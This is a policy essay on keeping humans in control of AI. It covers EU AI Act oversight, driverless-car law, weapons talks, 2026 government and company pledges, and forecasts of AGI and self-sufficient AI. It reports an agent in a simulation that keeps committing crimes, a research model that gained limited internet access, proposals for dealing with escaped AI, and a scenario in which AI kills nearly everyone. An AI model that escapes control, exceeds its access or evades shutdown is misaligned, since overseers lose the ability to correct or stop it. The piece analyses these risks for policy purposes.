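AI Frontiers argues that states should keep the option of personhood open. An AI agent with goals of its own would need money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these might make it obey the law. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) provides some early evidence against this. In its simulated society of AI agents, one agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 punishments and typically committed another crime within an hour of game time. Anchor's instructions told it to create conflict, so it is a poor guide to how an agent that wanted to make money would react. But its behavior shows that a punishment may achieve nothing if it doesn't affect what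 the agent is trying to do. Operators can change an agent's instructions, which is a good reason to keep punishing operators.

The Regulatory Review objects more narrowly that none of the bans has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing new science. A ban that lapsed after ten years unless legislators renewed it would protect the public just as well until then. Chesterman thinks most countries could make AI a legal person, but that all should refrain for now and instead require careful oversight and enough money to pay for any harm.

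### What Europe's oversight rule requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal duty of human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely with a button or similar control. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

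High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum. The Act is strictest about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

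Apart from those identity matches, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, and a human on the loop can be enough. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch, though experiments suggest they would miss many. It doesn't cover most AI systems, because they aren't high-risk, so the wholesaler could let its purchasing agent run unwatched. The Act excludes military AI, and research and testing before a product goes on the market. So Article 14 doesn't cover most of the AI research that agents now do inside AI companies, where a loss of oversight could matter most.

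### How the law removed the driver

Lawmakers can relax a rule that requires a human once a machine can do the job, as they have in road traffic law. The 1968 Vienna Convention, which binds most European countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under an amendment that took effect in 2022, an automated driving system meets this requirement if it complies with the relevant technical and national rules.

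Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, the company behind a self-driving system is responsible for how the car drives. While the system is in control, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for dangerous driving. A car with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator. If a self-driving car injures someone, its insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

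California took longer to give police a way to report traffic violations by driverless cars. In September 2025 police in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket, because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026 officers have been able to send notice of a violation to the car's manufacturer.

These laws replaced the driver with a company that has money, insurance and a licence that can be revoked, and none of them made the car a legal person. A company can also correct a fault in all its cars, while a fined driver can improve only their own driving. The cars now make their own decisions on the road, but legally they depend on an operator as much as before. Lawmakers could probably use the same solution for most civilian AI.

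### Talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. Governments have discussed one at the United Nations since 2014, under a convention on inhumane weapons. An expert group has been drafting possible elements of an agreement, including a requirement for human judgement and control suited to the circumstances. Its mandate, which ran until a conference in November 2026, was only to produce a draft for later negotiation. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In late 2025 more than 150 countries supported a UN resolution urging the group to finish, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

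Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could satisfy it by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets, without a person approving each one.

### Promises made in 2026

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails on which he wants international agreement:

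- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham was responding partly to a letter from the AI Security Institute about AI that could improve itself with little human involvement. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, but for now this is only an aim. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, Britain had no law specifically about AI in January, though it had already issued guidance telling regulators that being able to interrupt an AI system is vital.

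Burnham's principle also does not define control. A person who approves every action has control, but a board that could switch the system off and never looks at it also has control in a sense. The first guardrail comes closest to a definition, because people can't step in unless they can tell that something is wrong.

In America, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. It is voluntary, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a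 month later. Auditors could check whether a company can stop its own agents, but the accord doesn't require anyone to keep a person in charge of them.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system OpenAI has built that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That should be much faster than the three-day shutdown after the Hugging Face attack. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and OpenAI was slow to notice both that attack and the Medicare breach.

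OpenAI has also shown that it can stop training. After the two-week pause in some of its training in the summer, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its leading models without live internet access. Both pauses were short and voluntary, so they are little evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a long pause that let competitors overtake it.

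### Whether to ban full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) call for a firmer limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, arguing that the risks to people grow as they give up control. At the fourth of their five levels of agent, people decide which functions the agent has, and the agent decides which to use, when and how. At the fifth, the agent writes and runs new code, so people no longer set the limits on what it can do. Small mistakes can then build on one another, and an outsider who tricks the agent with false instructions can do far more damage. The researchers prefer agents that leave people some control, and say these too can save time and help people with disabilities.

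Adewumi and colleagues want responsible human oversight of every AI system, with the details left to each field. They reject a time limit on this rule because some of their reasons would still apply to much better AI. For example, people disagree about what is right, so no developer can give an AI values that everyone would accept. They also cite a rise in AI incidents reported in the press, from under 100 to over 600, after ChatGPT appeared. This is weak evidence about autonomy, since far more people were using AI by then and far more journalists were writing about it.

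The main argument against a ban is that it would give up real benefits. A rule that made the protective switches on an electricity grid wait for a person would cause blackouts. If driverless cars crash less often than people do, keeping human drivers would lead to more deaths. Adewumi and colleagues respond to the objection that people slow progress down by saying that people would feel useless if they were removed. They would keep human overseers even where full automation was possible and profitable, partly to give workers time to learn new skills. That is a reasonable argument for protecting jobs, but it might not persuade people who need faster progress, such as a patient waiting for a new medicine.

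A ban would also be hard to word. Ordinary coding agents already write and run new code, which puts them at Mitchell and colleagues' highest level. Their paper's definition is narrower, covering only code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", but a company could stay outside that definition by setting very loose constraints. Adewumi and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it depends on whether a responsible person oversees the system, but an inspector would still have to decide how much attention counts as oversight.

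The pressure to keep up with rivals who don't comply with these rules is hardest to resist with weapons, because cheating is easy to hide and a country that falls behind may lose a war. For AI-run companies, a ban on registration would achieve little, since one permissive state could register them for the whole world. A country could instead refuse to let a company open a bank account or sell to the public unless a named person or a solvent, human-owned business takes responsibility for it.

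A law could let an AI system act alone, as driverless cars do, as long as an operator could stop it and pay for any harm. This would probably keep most of the protection of a ban with far fewer drawbacks, but it wouldn't restrain an AI system that had escaped and ignored the law. The House of Lords Library describes a proposal for that case from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, which would make cloud companies liable for escaped AI systems running on their computers. The companies would then have a financial reason to find those systems and shut them down.

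## Forecasts of when AI could do without people

How urgent such laws are depends partly on how soon AI could manage without people. Forecasters' dates differ by decades, but many are forecasting different events, and some have not defined the event.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027". The report marks its own predictions a year later, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But it did not define AGI, and Jason Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this makes it unclear how anyone could mark this prediction.

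### What each forecast predicts

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI soon but define it differently. Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" could do the mental tasks that people typically can. He puts the chance of it before 2028 above 50% and provisionally estimates it at 65%, according to Digg (November 2026). Demis Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human mental abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. The Free Press Journal reported in October that he expects AGI within two to three years.

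The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a narrower milestone will arrive, the Automated Coder, which is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's dates became slightly earlier in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new ways of estimating them.

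Those dates assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. It may be slower, since more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a much broader event, the arrival of AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

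Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee forecast when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep copying itself indefinitely if everyone died. The table below also includes a survey of about 2,800 AI researchers from late 2023.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI can do the mental tasks people typically can | Over 50% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human mental abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
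| Kokotajlo | AI replaces programmers at the leading AI company | Median of about mid-2028 |
| Lifland | The same | Median of about mid-2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms top professionals at 90% of non-physical work | Median of 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
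| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible by early 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median of 50 years, 10% to 20% never |

### Capability and adoption

Researchers in the 2023 survey forecast when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation. The instructions for both questions were to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption, so neither question was about which jobs people will actually give machines. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it came out 69 years later.

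The median date for every task was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, conducted just one year before, and the median date for every occupation was 48 years earlier. The newer survey is good evidence that recent progress surprised AI researchers, but it is poor evidence for any particular year because a small change in wording had a large effect on the answers.

Cotra's and Lee's forecasts depend on adoption. Cotra expects adoption to take the AI industry at most a couple of years, while Kapoor and colleagues expect organisations to determine how fast it happens.

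### What remains after separating the kinds of independence

Most of the early dates in the table concern independence in mental tasks only, while Cotra's and Lee's concern material independence. Hassabis's 2029 and Lee's 2076 could both be right, since AI could have every human mental ability and still need people to repair its power supply.

Lee accepts much of this. Before his conversation with Cotra, he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the mental abilities to be self-sufficient within ten years, but thought it would lack the necessary bodies. In Cotra and Lee, he added that his imagined society of people with earpieces could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people.

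None of the forecasters in the table gives a date for independence in decisions or in computing. People can hand decisions to AI whenever they like, and have already handed over some, so a date would mostly be a forecast of human choices. Independence in computing depends on how well companies guard their models and how hard anyone looks for escaped copies.

Some disagreement about ordinary jobs may also come from people picturing different work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of Anthropic's staff think AI will be capable of at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff work mostly at computers, while many other workers lift patients or mend roofs, so both groups could be right about their own jobs. But Anthropic's staff and the public also disagree about AI itself. 91% of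 the staff expect AI to be capable of a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults, and that question doesn't depend on the respondent's job.

A similar gap separates Legg's date from the panel's median of 2050. The panel's standard is higher, because AI has to outperform top professionals, not just match typical people. That could explain a few years of the difference, but probably not twenty. The rest seems to come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and especially about whether it will speed up its own development.

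### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra and Lee are forecasting the same event, so the 40 years between their median dates can't come from different definitions. Cotra's forecast relies heavily on AI research. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she describes three milestones for any industry. At "adequacy", machines can make some progress without people, however slowly. At "parity", losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing all the people. At "supremacy", the industry would do better without people, as chess programs now do.

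She thinks AI research could reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year, by about 2031. The resulting AI would need far less data to learn new skills, including operating robots and making chips. The remaining work would mainly be building enough machines and deploying AI in enough places. Her ten-year forecast allows until early 2036 for that, though she expects much of the physical automation to happen earlier, alongside the research.

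Lee thinks that even with a working prototype of a robot as capable as a person, building 100 million or more that were cheap and easy to repair would take 10 to 20 years. Subtracting this from his median of 50 years suggests he expects the prototype in 30 to 40 years. Medians don't strictly subtract, but the rough figures show that he and Cotra disagree more about when a good enough robot will exist than about how fast factories could copy it.

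Waiting would take a very long time to show whether Cotra or Lee is right. Suppose someone initially thinks they are equally likely to be right, and takes Cotra to mean a 50% chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years and Lee to mean about 5%. If ten years pass without it, that person should favour Lee by only about two to one, because this result had about a 95% chance under Lee's forecast and a 50% chance under Cotra's. Track records and early signs are therefore more useful than waiting.

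### How forecasts about software turned out

Most people have recently underestimated how fast AI software would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

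The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may again be underestimating how fast AI is improving. In April and May, when the best time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. If that horizon has doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November for its horizons, it will be about 7 hours at the end of the year. At that rate it would pass eight hours in early 2027, but the experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030.

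Cotra has admitted to underestimating software too, but she may have overcorrected. In January, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the leading 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In March, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's November estimate of about 40 hours is well above her first median but less than half her second guess. METR had changed its tasks by then and the measurement is rough, so 100 hours remains possible.

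The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. *AI 2027* was about right in predicting that Chinese models would be some six months behind the best American ones. But it wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and that the leading American company would have much better security than any company has. The group considers the scenario's biggest error to be its prediction that public attention to AI would grow, because a survey showed no increase.

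The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they published their method. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI builds a robot economy and kills nearly everyone in 2030. At three quarters of the scenario's speed, that would happen in about 2032. But the grades mostly cover the easier part of the scenario, and events so far provide little evidence about robot factories, which come later.

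The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's model for *AI 2027* had. Four months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their dates about a year and a half earlier.

### An example of extrapolating software progress

The August update includes a calculation simple enough to check. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If the benefit (the uplift minus one) doubles every T months, the time until the Automated Coder arrives is

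T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift and U is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. The benefit therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting in August 2026, that leads to about May 2028.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Months needed | Arrival |
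|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The last row uses roughly the lowest uplift that Kokotajlo considers possible. This lower figure cuts today's benefit to a twenty-fifth but delays the result by less than two years. The result depends almost entirely on whether the benefit keeps doubling, and the evidence for that comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may not know how much faster AI makes them.

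Kokotajlo is encouraged that two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates. But the same people chose the numbers for all three methods, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have unconsciously biased them. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### What driverless cars suggest about the physical world

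Forecasts about driverless cars, by contrast, were too optimistic. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it did not.

Waymo also expanded much more slowly than it had planned. In 2018 it announced a deal with Jaguar for up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production, or by about 2022. In October 2026 it had 4,000.

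Lee recalls that ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%. Nobody could predict how long it would take to cut errors by a factor of 100. Once the software worked, Waymo still needed factories, money and permission from regulators.

The comparison may be too pessimistic for robots inside the AI industry. A robot that drops a part in a fenced-off chip factory does much less harm than a car that hits a pedestrian, so its owner can use it while it still makes mistakes. Planned Obsolescence also argues that the AI industry is not heavily regulated and that its companies are eager to automate. But a chip factory can't tolerate many errors either, since a mistake may ruin weeks of production.

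Success in forecasting software progress is, on its own, weak evidence about which side is right about the physical world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted events in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters who agree on next year's test scores can still differ on what those scores mean for ordinary work.

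However, if AI research speeds up as much as Cotra expects, better AI could solve robotics problems that have held people up for decades, and the history of driverless cars would be a poor guide to how fast robots will improve. Someone would still have to make the robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, assume a large leap in what robots can do and treat the speed of production as a separate question, because robots can't be copied like software.

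### Signs to watch

Cotra and Lee agree on several signs to watch for over the next two to three years, but Lee gives more weight to humanoid robots and Cotra gives more to automation of any kind.

| Sign | What it would mean | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More humanoid robots | A rapid rise, even in mediocre ones, would suggest to Lee that he is wrong | Over 38,000 shipped in nine months, with first-half shipments nearly four times the previous year's |
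| Humanoids doing a growing share of jobs | Lee could then imagine full automation after a decade or so | About 4,000 went to factories and warehouses in the first half of the year |
| Lower cost and easier repair | Fast improvement would bring Lee's date closer | An average price of about $27,000, but little public evidence on breakdowns |
| Better hands | Cotra wants to know whether engineers can't make good hands or merely lack a reason to pay for them | Most robots still grip with two jaws |
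| Robots that cope with unfamiliar situations | Stagnation would push back Cotra's date for the robot route | Some early successes, but frequent failure outside the training data |
| Machines taking over more of the AI supply chain | Cotra's date would move back if this didn't happen | Nobody has measured how many people AI still needs |

Growth in the number of robots clearly favours Cotra's forecast. The other signs are closer to what Lee expects, because few humanoids do useful work and their hands are still poor. If the number of humanoids working in factories rises as quickly as total shipments and the robots last for years, Lee's median of 50 years will look much too long.

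Waymo aims to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which would be a fivefold expansion in just over a year. Reaching that target would weaken Lee's argument that physical technology spreads slowly even after it works. If Waymo falls far short while AI takes over programming on Kokotajlo's schedule, that would support Lee's distinction between software and the physical world.

These signs would give little warning of Cotra's other route, in which superintelligent AI invents tiny machines that copy themselves. Robot sales could stay low until shortly before that invention. The most useful early evidence would be AI systems making major discoveries in laboratory biology and chemistry with less and less help from people.
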